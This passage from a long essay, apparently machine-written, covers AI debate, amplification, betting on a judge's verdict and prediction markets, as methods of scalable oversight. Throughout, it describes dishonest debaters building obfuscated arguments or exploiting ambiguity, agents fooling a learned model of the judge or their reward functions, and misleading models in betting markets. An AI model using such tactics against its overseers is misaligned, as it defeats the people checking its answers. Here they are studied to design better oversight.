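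Training needs far more debates than a person could judge. Someone who spent ten minutes on each of a million debates would need 19 years without a break. Irving and colleagues propose having people judge some of the debates and training a model to predict their rulings on the others. They could check the model by comparing its ruling on a debate with a person's. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model doesn't have to be as capable as the debaters.

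Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, had made a similar proposal for online forums. A trusted moderator would judge a few comments, and a model would use readers' votes to predict what the moderator would have decided about the rest. In the discussion of that proposal, someone pointed out that an attacker could have several fake accounts vote in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator was bound to hide. Once the model had learned to link that pattern with hidden comments, the attacker could use it to get any comment he disliked hidden. Debaters might likewise find statements that impress a model of the judge more than they would impress the judge. Irving and colleagues note that AI systems can already learn to fool their reward functions.

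After training, the system doesn't need to debate, and a user can take the agent's opening answer to a question. The 2014 scheme has to run on every new question, even if Judy seldom has to listen, because the prospect of a hearing deters false claims. A trained agent answers without that prospect, so its user relies on the behavior it learned when a judge, or a model of one, decided whether it won.

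### What remains of the odds

When an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, Bob can normally win by attacking any one of them, so Alice would lose even if the evidence as a whole supported her. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could require agents to give a probability for each point. If Alice says there is a 60% chance that study Z measured job losses correctly, Bob has to show that 60% is too high, not just that the study is uncertain.

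In debate, Alice uses these percentages to state her confidence in the evidence as part of her argument, whereas Christiano's odds are forecasts of Judy's verdict. Alice is penalized for exaggerating only if Bob challenges her and wins.

A reader commenting on the proposal by Irving and colleagues thought this would still put Alice at a disadvantage. Bob could spend more time on each of her points than she had, then attack the one where she was most overconfident. Suppose she has a 10% chance of overstating any given point, independently of the others. Bob's chance of finding something to attack rises from 10% if she makes one point to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if she makes ten, even though she is just as careful with each. Alice could reply that she did as well as anyone could in the time she had, but then the judge would need some idea of what good reasoning under time pressure looks like.

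A mathematical model of debate comes closer to an actual wager. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, have each debater answer with a number between 0 and 1. The debaters then reveal facts about the world, and the judge updates her belief. Each debater loses more reward the farther their answer is from the judge's final belief, and gains more the farther the opponent's answer is from it.

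Suppose Alice answers 0.8, Bob answers 0.3, and the judge ends at 0.7. Alice is off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.4, so Alice gains the difference, 0.3, and Bob loses the same amount. If both argue as well as they can, a debater does best by answering with the belief the judge will hold at the end. If that belief depends on who speaks last, the best answer is somewhere between the two possible beliefs. This is essentially a bet on the verdict, and the opening answers provide the forecast that Christiano hoped to get from odds. Kovařík and Carey don't mention betting, however. They cite the 2018 paper as their starting point and list amplification among the related proposals.

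### Amplification, the origin that Irving and colleagues report

Amplification starts with a question that a person can't answer but can divide into easier ones. If the question is about raising the minimum wage, she might ask an AI system how many jobs an increase would eliminate, which households would receive the extra pay and what else the money could buy. She combines the replies into an answer, and the AI system trains on that answer until it can answer the original question directly. She can then use the system to help with harder questions.

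In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes this as a way to keep the overseer ahead of the AI system she is training. At first she is more capable than the system and can train it alone. As it improves, she uses several copies of it as assistants, and he hopes that she and the copies together will always be more capable than the single system they are training. By the end, she contributes very little herself.

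Irving and colleagues divide amplification into asking subquestions, answering them and checking how the answers fit together. The answering part resembles a debater, and the checking part resembles the judge. The questioning part learns to imitate people, but if it instead learned to ask whatever would expose inconsistencies in the answers, it would behave much like the opposing debater.

Debate can need fewer steps than amplification. Suppose there are 16 possible vacation destinations and the judge can compare any two. Amplification would halve the list at each level of questions, so it would take four levels to reach one destination. In debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if there is one. The difference disappears if the questioner in amplification also learns to compete against the answerer.

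In the 2018 paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification." In 2019, Irving told the Future of Life Institute that amplification came first and that debate was a version of it. The summary of that interview also lists AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an inspiration, which fits the paper's many comparisons with Go and its plan to train agents by having them play against themselves.

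Later interviews add less about the history. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told AXRP (2021) that debate was closely related to amplification, but that doesn't show which idea led to the other. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving defined debate in its most general sense as having models critique themselves, which includes neither stakes nor a tree of subclaims.

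### Complexity theory as a source

Amplification and debate correspond to two ways of defining PSPACE. A computer can explore a problem by repeatedly dividing it into smaller ones, as in amplification, or two players can take turns making moves, as in debate. Someone who knew both definitions and had started from amplification could have looked for the corresponding game. Irving and colleagues use the two definitions to explain why amplification and debate should have similar abilities, but they don't say they found debate this way.

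The proof in the 2018 paper relies on a standard theorem from a textbook by Michael Sipser, which converts a problem in PSPACE into a game of alternating moves. The paper cites none of the work on weak verifiers and competing provers that began in 1988, which looks like an obvious ancestor, and no research on refereed games or earlier debate systems in complexity theory. Its citations therefore support only a debt to the general theory of alternating games.

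### How much came from the betting scheme

Christiano worked on both proposals for much the same purpose, and their examples are similar. One narrows from the trees of North America to one hill, and the other from a large range of numbers to a single number.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can invent this kind of narrowing independently, as Teutsch and Reitwießner say they did. Kovařík and Carey arrived at something close to a verdict bet while citing only debate and related proposals. Two people trying to save a judge time could easily come up with similar ideas, and so could one person who worked on the problem on two separate occasions.

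In Christiano's *Human arguments and AI control*, two physicists compete and the more persuasive one earns the reward. This contest is closer to the 2018 game than the trees are, since it already includes most of that game and needs no wagers. Christiano was apparently considering it alongside the betting scheme, as another approach to the same problem.

Christiano was still thinking about the betting scheme in December 2016, about a year and a half before the debate paper. In *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, Dai (2016) compared Christiano's plan for forum moderation with an earlier one by Vitalik Buterin, in which people would bet on what moderators would decide. Christiano replied that algorithms could bet too. Moderators would review a post only when disagreement lasted long enough for the profit to pay for their time, "as in my proposal for arbitrating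 disagreements". He hoped that similar systems might one day organize policy discussions with much higher stakes.

That exchange shows that he regarded bets and trained models as two ways to predict a judge who was impractical to consult every time. The 2018 paper uses a trained model for this, without any bets. For the trained model, Irving and colleagues cite Christiano's 2017 work with other researchers on learning from human preferences. They mention neither the moderation plan nor the betting scheme, so their citations don't show that he dropped bets in favor of trained models.

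The 2014 betting scheme may also have influenced debate indirectly, through amplification. In that scheme, Judy uses the odds on smaller claims to answer a larger question, and the arguers can divide those claims again. If an AI system's answers replaced the odds, the result would look much like amplification. Again, this resemblance is the only evidence of influence.

The missing citation doesn't rule out an influence, since researchers often don't cite old blog posts. Christiano could also have connected the two proposals when he reposted the 2014 essay in January 2020. A reader asked how a non-expert could check the work of malicious AI experts who cooperated to mislead her. The debate paper was directly relevant to this question, but Christiano answered in terms of the betting scheme and didn't mention debate.

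## Do the odds tell the judge what she would conclude?

Irving and colleagues' debate game produces no odds, so a human judge, or a model that predicts the judge's rulings, has to judge every training debate. In the 2014 scheme, Judy can use the odds to skip most hearings. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 disputes, and each hearing takes Judy half an hour. If their odds converge on 90 of the disputes, she spends five hours on hearings instead of fifty and still has a probability for each dispute she skipped.

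Those probabilities need to be calibrated. If Judy heard every claim that the odds put at 70%, she should accept about 70% of them. She also wants odds that separate strong claims from weak ones, because odds of 50% on everything could be calibrated but useless to her.

She would have trouble checking either of these. She hears a dispute only when the odds stay apart, so she never finds out how she would have ruled on claims where the odds converged. To learn that, she would have to hear a few of those claims, chosen at random, which isn't part of the scheme in Christiano's essay.

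### Wealth, risk and the wish to persuade

In 2020, the LessWrong user cousin_it warned that a difference in wealth could distort the odds. An example with invented figures shows how large the distortion could be. Alice has $300 and Bob has $100,000. Each puts their own chances of winning at 60%, and a hearing would cost Judy $50. The example assumes that for both Alice and Bob, losing half their money would hurt as much as doubling it would please them.

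Alice thinks she has a 60% chance of winning a $250 prize, but she will pay at most 49% of its value. Bob will offer almost 60%. Judy would make about $23, and raising the prize doesn't help, because the share Alice offers keeps falling. When the prize reaches about $475, Alice offers only 40%. The market then clears, and Judy concludes that Bob has a 60% chance, although Alice and Bob were equally confident.

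Christiano replies that an arguer need only risk as much as Judy's time is worth, which is roughly right when both arguers are nearly certain. If each offers 95%, a prize of about $56 pays for the hearing, and each risks about $53. But if each offers 60%, each has to risk $150, three times the value of Judy's time. Alice might find backers, since Christiano counts the money of everyone who expects Judy to agree with her. If Alice and her backers can't raise enough, Judy can hand out attention points instead.

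Giving Alice and Bob equal budgets of points removes the difference in their wealth. If they also have the same attitude to risk, their offers will fall together as the prize rises and meet at 50%. But a bold arguer can still outbid a cautious one who has the same evidence.

Christiano discourages arguers from overbidding to look confident by raising the stakes, but this makes the problem of wealth worse. Alice's offer mostly reflects how much she wants to persuade Judy when the stake is ten cents, and how much she can afford to lose when the prize is $475. Judy would need a stake in between, and there may not be one that suits both arguers.

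### Why rational people might refuse to bet

The no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, is a stronger version of lionhearted's worry that anyone who offers to bet against you probably knows something. It applies to people who start with the same beliefs, receive different private information, and have no reason to trade except that information. If they all reason correctly and know this about one another, none of them can expect to gain from a trade that everyone is willing to accept.

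Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a 50% chance of winning. Alice finds evidence that raises her estimate of her chances to 60%, and Bob finds equally strong evidence for his side. If they ignored each other's offers, each would pay $150 for a chance at a $250 prize. But Alice can infer that Bob would offer $150 only if he had found evidence too. If she gives his evidence the same weight as her own, her estimate returns to 50%, and she would be paying $150 for a chance worth $125. Bob reasons the same way, and both withdraw.

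If Alice and Bob care only about money and reason correctly, there are no situations in which both would accept the bet. If there were, neither would lose money on average across those situations. But one arguer's gain is the other's loss, and Judy also takes a fee, so their average gains would have to add up to less than zero, which is a contradiction.

Judy's fee comes from the disagreement that remains after each arguer has seen the other's offer. If the theorem applied fully, no disagreement would remain and nobody would ever pay for a hearing. The odds would converge without Judy, but Alice would earn nothing from a month spent studying wages, because Bob would stop betting as soon as her offer revealed what she had learned. Both might prefer to wait for the other to do the research, and their odds could then converge based on very little evidence.

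The theorem may not apply to real arguers, who may start with different beliefs or overestimate themselves. They may also accept an unfavourable bet because they want Judy to hear them, so the wish to persuade that distorts the odds can also keep the betting going. Hanson described another motive, using the 1989 announcement of cold fusion as an example. A company developing the technology could bet against it as insurance, and would then be risking its money only on its own ability to develop cold fusion if it was real. He also expected casual bettors to lose money to professionals, and these losses to pay for the professionals' research.

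Lionhearted would accept odds only slightly better than fair if arguments took little time to prepare, the bettors had plenty of resources, and there were enough bets for luck to even out. The theorem doesn't establish how close real people come to its conditions, or how good their odds are when they do bet.

### Markets on whether studies replicate

Hanson's proposal eventually led to a test with real scientists. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science!* quotes *The Atlantic*'s account of how the test began. The economist Anna Dreber was in a bar discussing a psychology study she thought was cute but unlikely to be true, and her roommate Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper. In 2012, Dreber and her colleagues persuaded the organiser of the Reproducibility Project, which was repeating published psychology experiments, to add betting markets.

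*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes how these markets worked and combines the 2015 psychology study with three later ones. Researchers first estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate. They then received tokens to trade contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. An automated market maker set the prices, the markets stayed open for 10 to 14 days, and the organisers exchanged the tokens for money at the end.

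In the table, a final price of 50% or more counts as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

| Project | Findings | Share that replicated | Average market price | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015 study) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
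| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The prices were informative. About half of the findings replicated, so someone who made the same prediction every time would have been right about half the time, while the markets were right 73% of the time. The results are less impressive project by project. In the 2015 study, always predicting failure would have been right 62.5% of the time, and in economics, always predicting success would have matched the market.

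The prices were also 14 percentage points too high on average. Judy could correct for a constant error, but the error ranged from less than 2 points in one project to more than 18 in another.

The surveys predicted the outcomes nearly as well as the markets did. The correlation was 0.58 for the prices and 0.56 for the average survey answers. The same people produced both, and they answered the survey first, so they had already thought about the questions when they traded. Perhaps Judy could get most of the benefit of a market by asking experts what they think. But the researchers in the surveys had little reason to mislead anyone, while Alice and Bob both want to win.

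Later studies reached similar conclusions. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues studied classic findings in social psychology and decision making. They conclude that markets can predict replications to some extent but are far from perfect, and that doing the replication is much more informative. PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) reports that human experts were "reasonably accurate" at forecasting replications in SCORE, an American research program that sampled 3,900 papers.

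These were bets on events, with a fixed statistical test for success. Judy needs to know whether people can also predict what a particular person would conclude.

### Forecasting one evaluator

*Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a test of this question. The evaluator, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, was known for checking claims in non-fiction books. She chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's, and spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research, and the organisers paid them according to how much they improved on the group's combined forecast.

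Van Nostrand spent six hours checking eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would check, so they had a reason to work on all of them. As in Hanson's audit lottery, chance decided which cases reached the judge. The organisers point out that she could check ten claims out of a hundred in the same way if they raised the rewards in proportion.

The main group, 19 forecasters recruited mostly from people interested in forecasting, predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well. Their combined forecasts scored about as well as someone who is 70% confident and turns out to be right. Her own three-minute estimates scored about as badly as someone who gives a 5% chance to something that then happens. A second group, paid workers from an online platform, did no better than those estimates. They hadn't been told that Van Nostrand would be the judge, which may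 have made her conclusions harder for them to predict.

The main group of forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and a companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, puts the group's return per unit of resources at 72% of hers. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been cheaper and nearly as good.

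Van Nostrand had also read the forecasters' sources and factual arguments, with their opinions removed, before she reached her conclusions. The organisers warn that this could have made the predictions self-fulfilling. That possibility makes it harder to tell how well the forecasters would have predicted her independent judgement, but it matters less for Christiano's scheme, in which Alice and Bob bet on what Judy will believe after hearing them. The project involved one evaluator and one book, and the organisers call it an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment.

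### Language models that bet on themselves

Christiano wanted AI systems to make the bets, so it matters whether they can predict their own success in an argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten language models on six policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately gave its chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100. They asked it to think of the number as a bet in dollars, but paid nothing out.

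On average, the models gave themselves a 73% chance of winning after their opening speeches and 83% after their final ones. The two models' chances should add up to 100%, but by the end their sum averaged 167%. In 62% of the debates, both models put their chances above 75%. Models that debated copies of themselves raised their estimates from 64% to 75%. Even when told in the prompt that their chance was exactly 50%, they ended at 57%.

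If these numbers were offers in Christiano's scheme, Judy could cover a $50 hearing with a prize of only about $75. She would hear nearly every dispute, so the odds would save her almost no time. These models disagreed far too much, which is the opposite of the problem the no-trade theorem predicts.

Real losses might have made the models more cautious. It also helped when Prasad and Nguyen told them to consider why the opponent might win. The models' confidence then rose by only 3 points during the debate, though it still ended at 70%. Judy would want to know whether the more confident model usually won. That remains unclear because Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably establish who had won, as the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves.

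These models were from early 2025, but newer models later that year were also overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and almost 40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The questions were about events, so the results don't show how well the same models would predict a judge's conclusion.

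Betting might at least show which of its answers a model is confident in. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six others had answered maths and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, the three models also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency on each prediction, at even odds.

The models were right more often when they bet more. Of the 170 predictions with bets of at least 40,000 units, 168 were right, compared with 74% of those with bets of 1,000 units or fewer. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the runs without betting, the models gave only a yes or no, so the experiment doesn't show that Judy would learn more from a stake than from asking for a percentage. She also can't convert these stakes into probabilities, because at even odds a model would maximize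 its average balance by betting as much as it can on anything it considers more likely than not.

Adding more bettors may not help if they are copies of one model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got the same questions wrong. If the correlation between two copies' errors is *ρ*, *N* copies are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. The correlation was about 0.70, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies to hardly any more. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

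So the odds Judy sees can converge because the bettors share a mistake. Using different models reduced the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten bettors equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training on human preferences, which pushes the copies towards the same answers.

They also tested markets in which some of the models were trying to mislead. With nine dishonest models out of ten, the market was right 59.6% of the time, while a group discussion in which the models exchanged arguments, with no judge, was right 44% of the time. With one dishonest model, the discussion was right 74% of the time and the market 67.6%. Bets may therefore be more useful when Judy suspects that most of her experts are dishonest.

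### Training a model to predict the judge

A model can forecast Judy's verdict without people or models betting against each other. In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger (2020) proposed training one model to predict what a human will end up believing and a second model, the adversary, to change that prediction.

Suppose the first model predicts that Judy will give Alice's claim about the minimum wage a 40% chance of being true. The adversary looks for the argument that would move her furthest from 40%, perhaps a study that found no job losses. Given the study, the first model raises its prediction to 65%. The adversary then points out a flaw in the study, and the prediction drops to 55%. The two continue until the prediction stops changing. Judy reads all the arguments and says what she believes, and the first model learns from the difference between her answer and its predictions.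 After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the first model to answer questions.

The name comes from a comparison with a trader who can change the thing he is betting on. If a share that pays $1 when Judy accepts the claim costs 40 cents, a trader with an argument that will raise her probability to 70% can buy at that price and make the share worth 70 cents. If his argument will lower her probability, he bets the other way. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody has an argument left that would change her mind.

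Unlike the arguers in the 2014 scheme, Hubinger's adversary stakes nothing and is rewarded in training for moving the prediction. It doesn't need an opponent who is willing to bet, so the no-trade theorem isn't a problem, and neither side can be richer. The prediction is also meant to account for every argument that might sway Judy, including those that neither Alice nor Bob would have reason to make.

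The adversary must optimize only for its next move. If it planned ahead, it could release its evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever his information changed the buyer's mind, and according to Hubinger, Christiano eventually rejected her idea because of this problem. Hubinger sees the requirement as an advantage because he thinks it would be easier to check that a model doesn't plan ahead at all than that its plans stop at the end of a debate.

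A commenter objected that the proposal requires more of Judy than debate does, because she has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments herself rather than just decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and she can add only two at a time. Debaters can narrow the dispute to one addition in about ten steps, while the adversary would have to take her through about a thousand additions. She could skip some of these by trusting the model's predictions for parts of the sum, but an error in those predictions would mislead her about the total.

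Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with language models in both roles and no human judge. They compared the first model's final answer with the one it gave before hearing arguments. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average net gain was 6.1% for the Qwen models and 2.7% for the GPT models. On questions about justice, the Qwen models gained 10%, while the GPT and Llama models did slightly worse than before. These gains show that arguments can sometimes improve a model's answers, but not that the model could forecast what Judy would conclude, because it was trying to answer the questions rather than predict anyone's verdict.

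## Can a dispute be narrowed to one step?

A judge can settle a dispute by checking a single step only if three conditions hold. The arguers must stick to their earlier statements, because otherwise a liar can change his story at every level. Someone must know which subclaim is false in order to direct the search to it. And the last step must decide the original question. Refereed computation, which uses hashes and bisection, meets all three conditions, but an argument about wages or forests may meet none.

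### Holding the arguers to their claims

Irving and colleagues tested the value of commitment in 2018 with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Two programs then saw a digit that the judge couldn't see. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the pen stroke until the judge had four or six.

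In one version of the game, the liar doesn't have to name a digit, and he wins if the judge picks any of the nine wrong digits. In the other, he names a wrong digit before anyone reveals a pixel, and the judge chooses only between that digit and the right one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest program wins, liar free to change | Honest program wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
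| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helps because the honest program can choose different pixels against each lie. If the liar calls a 7 a 1, the honest program can reveal the bar at the top. Having to compare only two digits instead of choosing among ten doesn't explain the last column. Irving and colleagues had the liar try all nine wrong digits on each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked, so for any fixed set of pixels, the right digit would have to beat all nine with or without commitment.

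The liar also gains less from seeing the other side's moves once he has committed. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest program won 81.5% of games when it moved second but only 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, it won 90.4% when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

The test leaves out most of what makes an argument hard to judge. A pixel can't be false, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. The judge classified all the chosen pixels together, so nobody had to narrow a large claim to a smaller one. Each program planned a move by trying out 10,000 continuations on the judge, which no debater can do with a person. The judge was also a fixed classifier, which has no opinions to defend and doesn't misunderstand words.

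A dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity more easily in words than in digits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement, wait to see where the debate went, and then choose whichever meaning suited him. Their remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the part of the argument now in dispute. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so for human debates they suggested that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead.

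### Flaws that neither arguer can find

Commitment doesn't help Bob if he doesn't know which of Alice's claims is false. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem after dealing with several simpler tricks. Their judges were online workers who had answered five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument without knowing the subject. The dishonest debaters found they could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

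They illustrate these obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and says that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which. If he guesses one, Alice splits that range in the same way.

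The method also works outside arithmetic. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it. If her answer is wrong, one of these two statements is false, and Bob can't tell which. She then defends each of them in the same way. In the version that Barnes and Christiano work out in formal logic, two rounds produce four statements and ten rounds produce 1,024. Exactly one of the statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

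If Bob has to name the false step, he now has one chance in 1,024 of being right. If the judge instead lets him win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could win against any long argument, including a correct one. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument and two people who disagree about whether it contains a mistake. Spot checks hardly help, because a judge who examined 100 of the 1,024 steps would miss the false one about 90% of the time. She would have to examine 512 for an even chance of finding it.

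Bets on the steps would mislead Judy too. Alice and Bob agree that any given step is almost certainly right, so in Christiano's 2014 scheme their odds would converge at about 99.9% on each one. Judy would hear no dispute about any step and would see 1,024 high odds supporting a false conclusion. Bob knows that the steps can't all be true, but separate odds on each step don't express that. He would willingly bet that RSA-2048 has factors, but a bet on Judy's verdict is riskier because she may see nothing wrong with Alice's argument.

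Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob has a short proof that the quick test works, and he could persuade the judge that someone would have found an error in it by now, whereas a failure to find the factors proves little. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically, so it is still unclear how often a new expert would find them.

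Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. The 2018 result about PSPACE had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano now thought that with real debaters, a judge could trust only conclusions that a debater has the computing power to verify.

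### When no single step decides the total

Bob might know exactly where he and Alice disagree and still have nothing decisive to show the judge. In Christiano's tree-counting example, the liar left out so many trees that Alice could find a hill where his figure was far too low. Suppose instead that Alice says there are 606 billion trees and Bob says 600 billion, with her figure 1% higher than his on every plot. They divide the continent as before and reach a hill where she says 606 and he says 600.

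A perfect count of that hill would still show who was right, but people overlook saplings and disagree about which shrubs count as trees. If counts of a hill are typically off by 3%, or 18 trees, and Alice is right, the count will land nearer to her figure only about 57% of the time. Judy could raise that to about 98% by averaging 140 hills, but she would no longer be settling the dispute with one step. The errors would also have to be independent. If the counter always overlooked 1% of the trees, each additional hill would make Judy more confident in Bob's figure.

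The result can depend on who picks the plot. Suppose Alice's figures are nearer the truth on 55% of the plots and Bob's on 45%. If Bob picks, he can choose a plot where his figure is nearer and win despite having the worse total. If Judy picks at random, Alice wins 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

Irving and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with simulations that involve chance. Suppose Alice simulates how a higher minimum wage would affect 1,000 workers, each with a 10% chance of losing their job. About 100 should lose their jobs, but Alice reports that none did. Bob can't object to any single worker's result, since each had a 90% chance of staying employed, but the chance that all 1,000 would stay employed is less than one in 10⁴⁵.

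Alice couldn't do this if the question fixed the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical agents could learn to predict such a simulation, especially a chaotic one. Bob could also point to a total that looks implausible, such as the number of job losses, though they don't think a revealing total always exists. Or he could present another plausible run that leads to a different answer, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against an honest simulation. Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

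Combining weak evidence is harder still, because the arguers may not agree on a rule for adding it up. Suppose 14 of 20 independent studies of the minimum wage favour Alice and 6 favour Bob, and each result is 1.5 times as likely if the side it favours is right. If Judy starts at 50%, she should end up about 96% sure of Alice's claim. Bob then proves that one of the studies favouring Alice is worthless. Judy's confidence should fall only to about 94%, but under the rules of the 2018 game Bob should win because he has exposed a flaw.

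Agents could guard against this by giving a probability for each point, as Irving and colleagues proposed, but Judy would still need to know how the points combine. Sometimes how they combine is the subclaim worth disputing. If all 14 of Alice's studies used the same data and together deserve the weight of one, Judy's confidence should fall to about 12%. Narrowing works well here if Bob thinks to challenge the studies' independence rather than any one study.

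Probabilities also need careful scoring. Suppose a step has a 98% chance of being right, and Bob says so while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by how much probability they gave to what turned out to be true. If the score is the natural logarithm of that probability, Alice scores about 0.02 points more than Bob when the step is right and about 5.3 fewer when it is wrong, which leaves her about 0.09 behind on average.

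They also brought back something like a stake by requiring a debater to give up a small part of their score to choose which branch the debate explores. Without this, dishonest debaters could keep a debate going by asking the same question repeatedly. If neither side will give up points, the debate ends.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response to obfuscation is to make Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Bob reads all the steps and names a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the argument is. Bob doesn't need unlimited computing power, even if Alice has it, because each step is simple enough for him to predict what a person would say about it.

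Their method also handles random simulation, without letting Alice choose what happens to the 1,000 workers. Alice states the probability of each random event, and she and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If Alice gives a worker a 10% chance of losing her job and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.45, the result is 0.07. This is below 0.10, so the worker loses her job. The result is random even if only one of them chose at random, provided neither saw the other's number first.

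Human judgement can be uncertain in the same way. In one of their examples, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study she thinks has a serious flaw. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. Like Christiano's odds, Alice's figure is a forecast of a human verdict, but the judge checks hers by collecting many verdicts.

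The guarantee holds only if small errors don't accumulate. Suppose that shifting the probability of every human answer by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* points. The number of judgements needed grows with *K*², so the method saves many judgements when *K* is small. But *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and then the judge might as well read everything. *K* is likely to be large for an argument that depends on a 1% difference on every plot of land.

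The constants are also far from practical. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, and it would guarantee the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance. The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of judgements grows than for planning an experiment.

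The larger problem is the length of the written argument. An AI system may reach an answer quickly by using concepts that people don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people could judge may then be too long for the system to produce. A shorter argument would have to omit some steps and supply them on request. Alice could then break her claim into subclaims that neither side can check, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

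### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to short arguments in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, makes the claim and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims but never has to say which one is false. Alice has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice has written a program with ten parts and says that every part works. One is faulty, but neither she nor Bob knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have one chance in ten of naming it. With betting, he instead gives each part a 90% chance of working. Alice picks part 4 and says that 90% is too low, and a person checks the part. If it works, she gains 0.1. If it doesn't, she loses 0.9. Since nine of the ten parts work, she breaks even on average. If all ten worked, she would gain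 0.1 every time.

A full debate repeats this over several levels:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The organisers make a random draw with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
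3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A draw from these shows whether the larger claim would hold. Alice gains or loses the difference between that result and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2. At the lowest level, a human ruling takes the place of the draw.

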